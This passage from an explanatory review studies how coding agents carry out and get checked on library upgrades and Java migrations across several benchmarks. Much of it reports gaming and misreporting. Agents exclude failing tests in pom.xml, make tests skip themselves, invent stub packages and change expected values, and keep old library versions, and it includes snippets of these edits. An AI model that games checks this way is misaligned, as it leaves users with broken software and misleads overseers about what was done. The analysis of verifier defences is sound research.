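In another case, the agent had to add support for a tool called repo-review, which sorts its checks into "families". The first search result was relevant, but others were about architectural software and legal documents, which use the same words. The agent used a general pattern for Python plugins that registered the plugin twice.

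### Reading the installed library

The code of the installed library always matches the version in use. An agent can search it with ordinary commands:

```bash
# Does glob 10 offer globSync?
grep -rn "globSync" node_modules/glob/dist --include="*.d.ts"

# Which methods does this version of HttpServletRequest require?
javap -cp javax.servlet-api-3.1.0.jar javax.servlet.http.HttpServletRequest
```

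The first command would show the new function that the js-wacz project needed. The second lists all methods of the Java interface, including `changeSessionId()`, which broke the fake web request in the first section.

Luo and colleagues analysed the logs of 2,030 DepBench runs, which cover ten combinations of model and harness on 203 upgrade tasks. Agents inspected the library's code or interface in 72% of the runs and looked at documentation, release notes or migration guides in 30%. All ten combinations inspected the code or interface more often than documentation, though by very different margins. These counts are approximate because they come from automatic labels.

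| GPT-5.5 in the harness | Runs that read documentation | Runs that read the library | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | 18 | 151 | 100 |
| Codex | 97 | 172 | 99 |
| OpenCode | 72 | 155 | 81 |
| Claude Code | 47 | 178 | 70 |

Reading more documentation was not associated with solving more tasks. GPT-5.5 almost never opened documentation in Copilot CLI, yet it did as well there as in Codex. The harnesses differ in many other ways, though, so the table can't show how much reading documentation would help within one harness.

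Library code is good for finding names, parameters and types, but it is a poor source for intentions. In the ArcadeDB task, for example, an agent could find the new exception in the query engine's code but would learn from the upgrade guide that the change was deliberate.

### DepUpgrader

Luo and colleagues turned their analysis of failed runs into a set of instructions called DepUpgrader. It is a skill, a text with general working instructions that a harness can load for a certain kind of task. It tells the agent to work in five steps:

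1. Set the target version in the manifest and lockfile, or confirm that it is already there.
2. Read the documentation for that version or the installed code, and write down each old function, its replacement, the edit it requires and the evidence for it. The agent must not guess replacements.
3. Search the project for imports, calls and old names, and if necessary for the project's own functions that wrap the library.
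4. Change all affected places consistently and leave compatible code alone.
5. Check the installed version, run the build and tests after the last edit, search again for old uses and read through the changes.

The third and fourth steps address a failure in renoglaab, a program that uses a Go library for the code-hosting service GitLab. Version 1 of the library changed the type of its identification numbers from `int` to the larger `int64`. GPT-5.5 changed the type in one part of the project, in both Copilot CLI and Codex, but left a helper function that converted the numbers back:

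```go
func listProjectMergeRequests(...) []int     // left by both agents
func listProjectMergeRequests(...) []int64   // expected by the held-out tests
```

Luo and colleagues count this as an incomplete migration, but the library's migration guide allows programs either to use `int64` or to convert the numbers to `int`. The agents chose a different permitted option from the project's maintainers, and they could not have learned from the guide which one the tests required.

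With DepUpgrader, GPT-5.5 solved 115 of the 203 tasks in Copilot CLI, up from 100, and 105 in Codex, up from 99. The original scores come from one run per task, and Luo and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

If 30 of the 203 tasks changed their result at random between two identical runs, each as likely to go from failure to success as the reverse, the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 tasks. A gain of six tasks would then be unremarkable, and a gain of 15 would be rare. The true number of unstable tasks is unknown, but the improvement in Copilot CLI is probably real and the one in Codex could easily be noise.

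Luo and colleagues also developed the instructions after studying failures on the same 203 tasks. The instructions contain no solutions to particular tasks, but they may work better on this benchmark than on other upgrades. Luo and colleagues tested all five steps together, so the gain could come from reading documentation, searching for old uses, or just being reminded to run the tests after the last edit.

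## Checking that an upgrade succeeded

An agent's own judgement that it has finished is poor evidence that an upgrade succeeded. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites the DeployBench benchmark, in which agents had to set up the software for a published experiment. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped too early, after running checks that covered only part of the task. The verifier therefore has to check independently that the program still behaves as it did before and that it actually uses the new version.

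Liu and colleagues settle for what they call approximate functional equivalence, which a verifier can assess automatically by building the project, running some tests and checking the versions in use.

### What a successful build proves

The quickest check is to compile the project with the new version, using `mvn clean compile` for Maven projects. If it succeeds, the classes and methods used in the source code exist in the installed libraries, with matching types. This would catch the missing JAXB package from the first section, but not the blocked reflection or the changed date format, because the compiler doesn't run the program. The command also skips the test folder, so it would miss the `FakeRequest` class that no longer fits the servlet library.

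`mvn clean verify` compiles the program and its tests, runs the unit tests, packages the program, runs the integration tests and applies any extra checks in the project's build file.

Liu and colleagues compared two checks on their 300 selected projects, using their simplest agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With `verify`, which includes the tests, 71.67% of the projects counted as minimally migrated. When they required only compilation, the figure rose to 97.67%. So 78 projects compiled on Java 17 but failed a later part of `verify`. Some of these may have failed for reasons other than a broken test, such as a packaging plugin that doesn't work on Java 17.

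The results of May and colleagues for migrations to Java 17, with models from 2024 and 2025, show a similar gap:

| | Compiles | Also passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% |
| OpenRewrite (no model) | 54.4% | 7.0% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% |

When compilation is the only check, o3-mini comes last, but it does far better than DeepSeek-V3 and OpenRewrite once the tests are included. A compile-only check can therefore rank the candidates in the wrong order.

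### What passing tests prove

A passing test shows that the program gave an acceptable result for that test's inputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that `verify` proves no more than `compile` does about a line that no test runs.

Passing all tests can mean very little in *MigrationBench*, where the median project has 2 test cases in the full set and 8.5 in the selected set. EJServer, a project in Amazon Science's *migration bench java selected*, has 10,089 lines and one test case. Spring Boot's project generator gives every new project one test, which checks only that the application starts. Such a test may reveal a missing library, but it would not detect a change in how the program prints dates.

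A test can also run broken code and still pass. May and colleagues describe an agent using o3-mini that moved the project ddd-leaven-v2 to Java 17 and newer Spring libraries. Afterward, Spring could no longer find a component that tracks shipment status. During a test, the application caught the resulting exception and logged it, so the test still passed. The build succeeded although part of the business logic no longer worked. The only measured sign of the failure was a drop in coverage, which *FreshBrew* also checks.

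One way to get more tests is to record what the original program does. For *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong and colleagues made a set of calls to each original program, saved the outputs as the expected answers, and later made the same calls to the migrated program. This gave 130,118 checks for 20 tasks. One check, for a web application called Conduit, confirms that a visitor who opens `/` ends up at `/#/`, because existing bookmarks depend on that address. Four models passed every other check for Conduit but failed this one.

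### Why tests cannot show that a migration took place

In a bug-fixing task, at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it, which is evidence that the agent did the work, but a migration starts from a program that already passes its tests.

Hong and colleagues state the problem formally. Let *R*<sub>A</sub> be the original repository, *R*<sub>S</sub> the one that the agent submits, and *O*(*R*) the observable behaviour of the program built from *R*. A successful migration has to meet two conditions:

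- **Preservation:** *O*(*R*<sub>S</sub>) = *O*(*R*<sub>A</sub>).
- **Migration:** the new technology builds the program, and the old technology is gone from both the repository and the build.

Now take any test suite *T* whose expected results come from the original program, and let rate(*R*; *T*) be the share of its tests that *R* passes. Then

```
rate(R_A; T) = 1     for every such T
```

An agent can return the repository unchanged, so that *R*<sub>S</sub> = *R*<sub>A</sub>, and get full marks without meeting any part of the migration condition. Adding tests doesn't help, because the original program passes every new test too.

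Hong and colleagues ran 520 attempts with models from 2026, and 118 passed every behavioural check. A separate audit of the code found that the agent had not carried out the migration in 30 of those 118.

Some migration tasks replace a whole technology, such as C with Rust. For a language-version migration, the verifier can run the tests on the new version, where the unchanged program may fail. Every unchanged project in *FreshBrew* fails, but *MigrationBench* does not exclude projects that already run on Java 17. The Java 17 compiler can still produce class files for Java 8, so a project can build with an old version number in its pom.xml. Passing tests don't show that these projects were upgraded, so the verifier needs other evidence.

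### The five criteria of MigrationBench

Liu and colleagues check five criteria for a migration from Java 8 to 17:

- *r*<sub>1</sub>: `mvn clean verify` succeeds on Java 17.
- *r*<sub>2</sub>: The compiled class files have major version 61, the number for Java 17.
- *r*<sub>3</sub>: The test classes and the names of the methods marked `@Test` are the same as before.
- *r*<sub>4</sub>: The number of test cases that Maven runs has not fallen.
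- *r*<sub>5</sub>: The dependencies have reached their latest major versions, according to a reference list.

A minimal migration meets the first four and a maximal migration meets all five. The success rates are:

```
η_minimal = (repositories that meet r1, r2, r3 and r4) / (all repositories)

η_maximal = (repositories that meet r1, r2, r3, r4 and r5) / (all repositories)
```

Every maximal migration is also a minimal one, so η<sub>maximal</sub> cannot exceed η<sub>minimal</sub>. The compile-only figure of 97.67% uses a weaker version of η<sub>minimal</sub> that replaces `verify` with `compile` and omits *r*<sub>3</sub> and *r*<sub>4</sub>.

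The class-file number is what exposes an untouched program. Anyone can read it with a tool from the JDK:

```bash
javap -verbose target/classes/com/example/Parcel.class | grep major
#   major version: 61
```

Hong and colleagues list *MigrationBench* among the benchmarks without a migration criterion. That seems wrong, since *r*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>5</sub> can each reject a program that passes all its tests. The *r*<sub>2</sub> criterion requires little, but some projects need only a new version number in pom.xml. It can also be too strict for libraries. Some publish Java 8 class files so that Java 8 users can keep using them, and these libraries would fail *r*<sub>2</sub> even if they worked on Java 17.

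The criterion *r*<sub>3</sub> compares the names of the test methods and ignores their contents. Comparing contents would reject valid migrations, because migrating often requires editing tests, as with `FakeRequest`. But an agent can keep a test's name and change what it checks, so the criterion gives only partial protection.

Test methods can keep their names and still not run, so *r*<sub>4</sub> counts the test cases that Maven executes. This criterion is reliable only if the count from before the migration is correct. If the verifier used one of the dataset's negative counts, such as −2, as the baseline, a migration that ran no tests would meet the criterion.

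The reference list for *r*<sub>5</sub> dates from November 2024, and any fixed list goes out of date. Spring Boot was then at 3.3 and has since reached version 4, so an agent that moves a project to 3.3 today meets the criterion but leaves the project a major version behind. *TimeMachine-bench* avoids the list by letting Python's installer choose among the packages released up to a set date. This works for any library, but the installer also respects upper version limits in the project's manifest, so the result isn't always the newest version.

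### Reading versions from the dependency tree

The verifier could look up each library's version in pom.xml, but that file often doesn't contain it. This is part of a constructed project called parcels:

```xml
<parent>
  <groupId>com.example</groupId>
  <artifactId>company-parent</artifactId>
  <version>7</version>
</parent>

<dependency>
  <groupId>com.google.guava</groupId>
  <artifactId>guava</artifactId>
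</dependency>
```

The entry for Guava, a general-purpose library from Google, has no version number. The project inherits it from `company-parent`, a file that many projects in the same company share. A script that reads only this pom.xml has nothing to compare with the reference list. Liu and colleagues therefore use the command `mvn dependency:tree`, which prints the versions that Maven has actually chosen:

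```
com.example:parcels:jar:1.0
+- com.google.guava:guava:jar:20.0:compile
+- com.google.code.gson:gson:jar:2.8.0:compile
\- junit:junit:jar:4.12:test
   \- org.hamcrest:hamcrest-core:jar:1.3:test
```

Each line of a dependency tree gives the group, the library, the file type, the version and the scope, meaning when the project needs the library. Some projects publish their trees. For example, *Project Dependencies* shows that the Apache Commons release plugin uses version 4.5.0 of commons-collections4.

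The dependency tree shows which version is used when several files set different ones. In a project with many modules, an agent may raise a version in the main pom.xml while one module still sets the old version itself. The tree also shows transitive dependencies, which don't appear in the manifest. If two libraries bring in different versions of a third, Maven normally uses the one closest to the project in the tree, and only the tree shows which version it chose.

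### A constructed project against the five criteria

Suppose parcels has 12 test methods, all written for version 4 of the test library JUnit. One runs with three inputs, so Maven reports 14 test cases. The reference list requires Guava 33, Gson 2 and JUnit 4, so only Guava is out of date.

The table shows the project in four states, each checked on Java 17. In the first, the project is unmodified. In the second, an agent has raised the Java version in pom.xml. In the third, it has also moved Guava to version 33, replaced a method that Guava had removed, and begun converting the tests to JUnit 5. In the fourth, it has added the `junit-vintage-engine` library.

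| Criterion | Unchanged | Java version raised | Guava raised, tests half converted | `junit-vintage-engine` added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*<sub>1</sub>: `verify` | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| *r*<sub>2</sub>: class-file version | **52** | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| *r*<sub>3</sub>: test names kept | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| *r*<sub>4</sub>: test cases run | 14 | 14 | **5** | 14 |
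| *r*<sub>5</sub>: Guava version | **20** | **20** | 33 | 33 |
| Result | fails | minimal | fails | maximal |

The unchanged project builds and passes all its tests on Java 17, as expected from the formal argument. Only the class-file version number and the Guava version show that it has not been upgraded.

The drop to five test cases comes from an easy, honest mistake. The agent converted one test class, with five cases, to JUnit 5 and left the others in JUnit 4. Once JUnit 5 is present, Maven uses it to run the tests, and JUnit 5 ignores JUnit 4 tests unless `junit-vintage-engine` is installed. The other nine cases still compile, so Maven reports a successful build without running them.

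Converting the remaining tests would have been the more modern repair, but it might have failed *r*<sub>3</sub>. JUnit 5 uses `@ParameterizedTest` instead of `@Test` for a method that runs with several inputs, so a strict comparison of `@Test` methods would count that method as missing.

If these four results came from four repositories, η<sub>minimal</sub> would be 2/4, or 50%, and η<sub>maximal</sub> would be 1/4, or 25%.

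### Checking versions in other languages

Python and JavaScript programs normally run from their source code, so there is no class file with a version number in it. The verifier decides which interpreter runs the tests and can print its version. For libraries, it can ask the package manager what is installed:

```bash
python --version     # the Python interpreter
pip show numpy       # the installed version of NumPy

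node --version       # the Node.js runtime
npm ci               # install exactly what the lockfile lists
npm ls glob          # every installed copy of glob
```

`npm ci` fails if package.json and the lockfile don't match, so it catches an agent that edited only package.json. npm can also install several versions of a library side by side. After an agent upgrades glob to version 10, `npm ls glob` may still list an older copy that another library needs, so the verifier has to check the version that the project itself uses.

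Checking installed versions is especially important in *TimeMachine-bench*, where the new libraries are already installed and, as Fujii and colleagues point out, an agent could make the tests pass by downgrading them. A verifier can rule this out by running the agent's code in a fresh environment, as *SWE-CHAIN* does with a separate container built for the target version.

A project can list the correct packages and still fail to load them. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* cites a study called SetupX, in which 90% of Python repositories passed a check that looked for missing imports without running the code, but only 38% passed when the researchers imported the dependencies. The study tested newly set-up projects rather than upgrades, but an upgraded library can fail to load in the same way, and importing it to check takes seconds.

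### Library upgrades and held-out tests

In many library upgrades, the tests can show that the work took place, because the project's maintainers changed the tests along with the code. A verifier can then use fail-to-pass tests, which *SWE-CHAIN* defines formally. Let *Q* be the test suite of the new release, and let *r*(*q*, *c*) be the result of running test *q* on code *c*. The tests that belong to the upgrade are

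```
U = { q in Q :  r(q, c_old) is "fail" or "error",  and  r(q, c_new) is "pass" }
```

The definition includes errors because a test that calls a function missing from the old code crashes before it can compare anything. The old code passes every test in the suite *T* of the previous argument but, by construction, none of the tests in *U*, so an agent that does nothing gets zero.

*SWE-CHAIN* calculates two main scores from these tests. Resolving is the share of *U* that passes after the agent's work. Precision is the number of tests in *U* that pass, divided by that number plus the number of unrelated tests the agent broke. If 30 of the 40 tests in *U* now pass and the agent broke 10 unrelated tests, resolving is 30/40 and precision is 30/(30 + 10), so both are 75%.

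DepBench's held-out tests check upgrades in different ways. Luo and colleagues describe the project 29k, which moved from version 3 to version 4 of OpenAI's JavaScript library. Its new test replaces the library with a mock that has the structure of version 4, so changing only the import is not enough to pass. AxonFramework's tests refer to the `jakarta` packages and do not compile until the project's own code has moved to them too. The test for create-typescript-app, a tool that generates new projects, compares the generated files with a stored copy that specifies version 9 of the package manager pnpm.

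These tests can serve as a version check. Luo and colleagues had language models label the 1,262 failed runs of their 2026 agents, and in 154 of them the agent had made no effective upgrade. Gemini 3.5 Flash in the OpenCode harness accounted for 70 of these.

DepBench's four-state validation may still let an agent succeed without doing anything. It requires the maintainers' repair to fail on the old library version, but it never runs the old, unrepaired program with the held-out tests. Suppose an upgrade renames a function that only the main program calls, and the maintainers' test patch changes only a data file. The old program may pass those tests on the old library, so an agent that changed nothing would succeed. The risk is greatest in the 47 tasks whose held-out tests change only test data or setup. Luo and colleagues did examine whether the tests distinguish a repair from no change,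 which should have exposed some of these cases. Checking the installed library version before running the tests would rule out this kind of false success.

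## How agents pass the checks without doing the upgrade

An agent that cannot repair a failing build can often still make it pass, for instance by disabling the failing test or keeping the old library. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent meets the measured criterion without doing the intended work. The agent need not intend to deceive. In *FreshBrew*, May and colleagues told each agent that a clean run of `mvn verify` was "how we are going to evaluate your success", so it is not surprising that some agents did whatever made that run succeed. Fujii and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in Python migrations, where models prioritised passing the tests over correct behaviour.

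An agent can take a shortcut by tampering with the tests, the program or the required version. In the table below, "possible" means researchers warn about the shortcut or the tools allow it, but the upgrade studies describe no particular run in which an agent took it.

| Target | Shortcut | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Delete them | Possible |
| Tests | Exclude them in the build settings | Seen in an upgrade |
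| Tests | Make them skip themselves | Seen in an upgrade |
| Tests | Weaken what they check | Seen in other coding tasks |
| Tests | Make the build ignore their failures | Possible |
| Program | Remove a module that does not compile | Possible |
| Program | Catch an error and hide it | Possible |
| Program | Replace a library with a stand-in | Seen when agents set up projects |
| Version | Leave the old version in place | Seen in upgrades |
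| Version | Change only the declared number | Possible |
| Version | Keep a copy of the old library | Possible |
| Version | Add a layer that restores old behaviour | Seen in an upgrade |

### Switching off the tests

DaisyDiff is a Java library that compares HTML pages. When Gemini 2.5 Flash migrated it to Java 17 for *FreshBrew*, two unit tests failed in the new environment. The agent did not repair the incompatibility. It edited pom.xml so that Surefire, the Maven plugin that runs unit tests, left both tests out. With invented names, such an edit looks like this:

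```xml
<artifactId>maven-surefire-plugin</artifactId>
<configuration>
  <excludes>
    <exclude>**/FirstFailingTest.java</exclude>
    <exclude>**/SecondFailingTest.java</exclude>
  </excludes>
</configuration>
```

The agent excluded tests in pom.xml, which did not technically break the prompt's rule against deleting tests or commenting them out.

Another Surefire setting, `<testFailureIgnore>true</testFailureIgnore>`, would be even harder to notice. With it, the plugin runs every test and reports the failures, but the build still succeeds. *FreshBrew* mentions changed build settings that suppress errors as one of the behaviours the benchmark should catch. `testFailureIgnore` would leave the number of tests unchanged and barely affect coverage, because a failing test still runs the code up to the point where it fails.

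The second case comes from native-lib-loader, which loads libraries written in languages such as C into a Java program. Its `NativeLoaderTest` adds a JAR file, a package of compiled Java classes, while the program is running. It does this by using reflection to call `addURL`, a protected method of `URLClassLoader`. That works only if Java's own class loader, which finds and loads classes, is a `URLClassLoader`. It was in Java 8, but since Java 9 it has been a different, internal class. The Java specification never required it to be a `URLClassLoader`.

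GPT-4.1 put the failing call inside a condition and made the test skip itself on newer Java versions. In simplified form:

```java
@Test
public void loadsNativeLibrary() throws Exception {
    ClassLoader loader = ClassLoader.getSystemClassLoader();
    if (!(loader instanceof URLClassLoader)) {
        return;   // Java 9 and later: the test ends here and passes
    }
    // the original test, which calls addURL by reflection
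}
```

The problem was in the test, so the library itself may work on Java 17. But after the edit, no test runs the code that this one used to cover, so nobody knows whether that code works. A real repair could create a new `URLClassLoader` for the JAR file and load the classes through that.

Agents can also leave a test running and change what it expects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists weakened assertions, rewritten expected outputs and added skip markers among the ways agents tamper with tests in general coding tasks. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* describes an example. In its experiment, a test added to nonebot2, a Python framework for chatbots, compared a signature with a value computed from a secret key that was not in the repository. The agent searched for the key and tried to guess it. Then it invented one, wrote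 a replacement package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match. Its instructions did not forbid this.

The nonebot2 agent was setting up a project, not upgrading one. The equivalent in an upgrade would be changing "19-Mar-2024" to "19 Mar 2024" in a test after moving to Java 17.

### Breaking or removing part of the program

In the third *FreshBrew* case, ddd-leaven-v2, the agent did not change the tests. This project, described in the previous section, lost its shipment status tracker although its tests passed. o3-mini fixed all the compilation errors by updating libraries in `pom.xml` and treated the task as finished when the build succeeded. It ignored a `NoSuchBeanDefinitionException`, Spring's error for a missing component, which the application's event publisher had caught and logged.

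May and colleagues count this as reward hacking, which seems a little harsh. Users lose the shipment tracker whatever the cause, but the agent added nothing to hide the error, since the code that caught it was already part of the application. The agent may just not have read the log closely, and a developer in a hurry could make the same mistake.

An agent could create the same situation deliberately. For example, a few extra lines would silence the exception from the key store code in the first section:

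```java
try {
    f.setAccessible(true);
} catch (RuntimeException e) {
    // ignored
}
```

Any test that does not go on to use the field would pass.

An agent can also remove a module. A Maven project with several modules lists them in its main pom.xml, and deleting one line from that list takes the module and its tests out of the build. May and colleagues expect their coverage rule to catch this, but coverage is a ratio and can go up when code is removed. Suppose tests run 6,000 of a project's 10,000 lines, so coverage is 60%. If an agent drops a module with 2,000 lines, of which tests ran 800, the build has 8,000 lines with 5,200 covered, and coverage rises to 65%. The rule would catch this only if the verifier still included the removed lines in the total.

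Agents also write stubs for libraries they cannot install. A stub has the right function names but none of the real functionality. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* tested agents on four small projects that each needed an unobtainable package, such as one on a private server that requires a password. Almost all the agents wrote a stub after a normal install failed. The tests then passed, and the two setup tools being evaluated mostly recorded a success. The same problem can arise in an upgrade if a project depends on a company's private library that has no release for the new Java version.

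### Keeping the old version

Leaving the program untouched is the simplest shortcut, and the previous section explained why tests alone may not reveal it. An agent can also raise a version number that has no effect:

```xml
<properties>
  <java.version>17</java.version>
</properties>
<!-- further down, in the settings of the compiler plugin -->
<release>8</release>
```

A project's pom.xml can name Java 17 while the compiler still writes class files for Java 8. *MigrationBench* would reject such a project because it checks the class-file version. *FreshBrew* does not check the version, so it would accept the project if the code built and passed its tests on Java 17 with the same coverage.

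For a library upgrade, an agent could install the new version and go on using the old one. The js-wacz task from DepBench, which moves the file-search library glob from version 8 to 10, shows how little this would take:

```json
"glob": "10.3.3",
"glob8": "npm:glob@8.1.0"
```

The second line uses an npm feature that installs a package under a different name. `index.js` could then import from `glob8` and otherwise stay unchanged. The manifest would list the required version, the maintainers' new test file could import the glob 10 it needs, and the old code would still do the work. The tests would pass as if the upgrade had succeeded. Luo and colleagues describe no run that did this, but they checked only whether the maintainers' own repair works without the upgrade.

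In the last kind of shortcut, the project does use the new library, but extra code undoes the change in behaviour. The two GPT-5.5 agents that failed the ArcadeDB task, one in Codex and one in Copilot CLI, did this by adding or changing a local version of the query engine's `NumberHelper`, so that a sum too large for a `long` gave the old result instead of the new exception.

An agent may also game the verifier's measurement. *XStack* (2026), a benchmark that moves machine-learning projects to a new framework, blocks the old framework, PyTorch, at runtime, so an agent cannot pass by leaving the code unchanged. The agent's target is the result that the original project reports. While building the benchmark, the researchers saw two attempts to game this target. One agent's code clamped the measured value, and another run copied a checkpoint, a file containing an already trained model. They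 report that neither incident affects the published results.

### What MigrationBench would accept

*FreshBrew* detected its three cases through coverage or by reading the logs. *MigrationBench* does not measure coverage, so it is worth working out what its five criteria would make of them. Two of the criteria do not help. All three agents had to move to Java 17 and could meet *r*<sub>2</sub> by setting the compiler accordingly. Whether they met *r*<sub>5</sub> depends on which library versions they chose, and the shortcuts do not affect that. The other three criteria give this:

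| Project | *r*<sub>1</sub>: build succeeds | *r*<sub>3</sub>: test names kept | *r*<sub>4</sub>: test count not lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaisyDiff | met | met | **not met** |
| native-lib-loader | met | met | probably met |
| ddd-leaven-v2 | met | met | met |

DaisyDiff keeps its test files, so the test names match, but Maven runs at least two fewer tests. Adding two empty tests would restore the number but change the list of names, which *r*<sub>3</sub> forbids. An agent could get around both criteria by adding inputs to an existing parameterized test, since each input counts as a test case.

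The result for native-lib-loader depends on how the verifier counts skipped tests. Amazon Science's *MIGRATION-BENCH* (2025), the description of the dataset, explains that the number of test cases comes from a line in Maven's output:

```
[INFO] Tests run: 1, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 0
```

Maven includes skipped tests in its `Tests run` count, so a project whose only test is skipped prints `Tests run: 1` and `Skipped: 1`. Apache Maven's *Surefire Report* for one of Maven's own components is consistent with this, listing 457 tests, 1 skipped, and a success rate of 99.8%. If the verifier reads the summary line after a migration the way the dataset's creators read it beforehand, a skipped test counts as run and *r*<sub>4</sub> is met. If the test instead returns early, as in the simplified code above, Maven reports it as passed rather than skipped.

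*MigrationBench* would therefore probably count native-lib-loader and ddd-leaven-v2 as successful minimal migrations.

### How often agents take shortcuts

*FreshBrew* gives a rough measure, because May and colleagues report success rates with and without the coverage rule. The rule rejects a migration if the share of lines that tests run falls by more than 5 percentage points. These are the results for Java 17, with models from 2024 and 2025:

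| | Passes the tests | Also keeps coverage | Share of apparent successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 52.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.7% | 47.1% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 30.9% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7% | 10.7% | 22% |
| OpenRewrite (no model) | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule removed about 25 of 228 projects. In a different harness, Google's Agent Development Kit, it removed only 8% of the same model's apparent successes. Each figure comes from a single run per project, so some of the difference may be chance.

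To choose the limit, May and colleagues classified each of 50 migration attempts as legitimate or reward hacking. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5%, and every drop above 5% came from reward hacking. The OpenRewrite row is consistent with this. OpenRewrite is a rule-based tool that does not skip tests to make a migration pass, and it lost no coverage, but that result covers only 16 projects, which were probably easy.

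A fall in coverage does not prove that the agent meant to cheat. ddd-leaven-v2 lost coverage through an oversight, and the parcels project from the previous section would have too, because a half-finished move to JUnit 5 left nine test cases not running. A coverage check can also miss reward hacking, since May and colleagues found many cases that lowered coverage by less than 5%. The 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is best read as the share of its successes that needed further review.

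The labels that Luo and colleagues collected for failed DepBench runs offer newer figures, from models released in 2026. Two language models chose the labels, and a third settled their disagreements. "Test tampering" required that the agent clearly weakened or bypassed a test, so harmless edits to test files do not count. "No upgrade attempted" covers runs in which the old version stayed in place. The table adds up the results for each model across its harnesses:

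| | Failed runs | Test tampering | No upgrade attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 358 | 25 (7.0%) | 27 (7.5%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 442 | 28 (6.3%) | 97 (21.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 462 | 18 (3.9%) | 30 (6.5%) |
| All | 1,262 | 71 (5.6%) | 154 (12.2%) |

Skipped upgrades seem to have more to do with the harness than with any strategy of the model. OpenCode runs account for 113 of the 154 skipped upgrades but less than a third of the failures. Agents in OpenCode also ran out of time more often than the others, so many of these runs may have ended before the agent reached the upgrade.

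The tampering figure leaves out the 768 successful runs, which Luo and colleagues did not label. The verifier puts the maintainers' tests in place before grading, so editing those test files doesn't help an agent pass, but an agent can tamper with a test and still succeed for other reasons. The labels are also uncertain, since agreement between the two models was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

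In Hong and colleagues' 520 runs, which included models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, honest failure was far more common than a successful shortcut. Agents passed every behavioural test without completing the migration in 30 runs, and failed both the tests and the migration audit in 150. Most agents that didn't finish the migration had also broken something, which looks more like a failed attempt than a trick. In another 252 runs, the agent completed the migration but broke the program's behaviour.

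These rates cannot be compared directly because each study defines a shortcut differently. *The Verification Horizon* uses a broad definition, and one of its examples of tampering is an agent that added a new test file to the web framework Django despite instructions not to change the test folder. That would probably not count under Luo and colleagues' definition.

### When a workaround is acceptable

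Some workarounds are official. An agent could give Surefire the option `--add-opens`, which reopens a closed package, so that the key store code runs on Java 17:

```xml
<argLine>--add-opens java.base/java.security=ALL-UNNAMED</argLine>
```

The tests would pass unchanged, and the project would meet *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>4</sub> with its coverage intact. But Surefire applies the option only while it runs the tests. Unless someone also adds it to the command that starts the program, the first user who reaches that line gets the exception. With the option in both places, the program works, and this is a supported, though temporary, solution. It works less well for a library, because everyone who uses the library would have to add the option too.

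Whether an agent should leave old library versions in place depends on the goal of the migration. Amazon Science's *Leaderboard* for *MigrationBench* defines a minimal migration as one that keeps dependencies at their original versions unless compatibility strictly requires a change. An agent that leaves Guava at version 20 in the parcels project therefore meets the minimal goal but fails the maximal one. By the same reasoning, Liu and colleagues' simplest agent was not cheating when it left most projects with old dependencies.

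Compatibility layers are similar. Many teams would happily keep `junit-vintage-engine`, which fixed the parcels project, for years. The `NumberHelper` change in ArcadeDB serves the same purpose, and it might have been the right repair in a language migration, where the program should behave as before. Luo and colleagues class the result as a wrong output, not as tampering, which seems fair because the instruction did not specify which behaviour to keep.

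Some edits that count as cheating in other tasks can be a necessary part of an upgrade. *The Verification Horizon* lists changing dependency pins as tampering with the evaluation, which makes sense for a bug fix, but an upgrade requires it. The paper also lists updating snapshots, which are stored copies of a program's expected output, but the maintainers of create-typescript-app had to update one when they moved the project to version 9 of pnpm.

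Even skipping a test can be legitimate. JUnit 5's `@DisabledOnJre` annotation turns off a test on chosen Java versions, and a maintainer might accept it for a test like the one in native-lib-loader if the agent explained why. GPT-4.1 made the test skip itself silently, so a reviewer who saw only the successful build would not know there was a skipped test to accept or reject.

Clearer instructions could settle much of this. *FreshBrew*'s prompt forbids deleting tests or commenting them out. It could also forbid excluding, skipping or weakening them, and ask the agent to list any tests it could not repair. However, agents do not always follow clear rules. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Qwen3.5 Plus invented the missing package in all 16 runs without a rule against it. When two sentences in the prompt forbade this and said to report the problem instead, the model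 still invented the package in 15 of 24 runs. Putting the same sentences in the project's contributor guide made almost no difference (21 of 24 runs), partly because many agents never opened the file.

The rule worked best in a purpose-built harness that also gave the agent a clear way to stop and report the problem. In that harness, neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna invented a package in any of 16 runs. Upgrade tasks rarely give the agent this option, although some of the upgrades in BUMP and VulnBump may have no solution. When an upgrade has no solution, an agent that must end with a passing build can only get one by taking a shortcut.

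## Making the checks harder to bypass

Copying the original test files back before grading takes about a second and undoes any edits the agent made to them. A benchmark can also have other agents search the migrated program for faults, which may take hours of model time per submission. The defences below are ordered roughly from least to most time and computation, and none of them stops every shortcut.

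### Restoring tests and build settings

For *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues apply the agent's changes and then restore all test files to their original state. This brings back deleted tests and undoes any weakened checks or added skips. It suits their migration tasks because they confirmed beforehand that the tests pass on the new library with the developers' patch.

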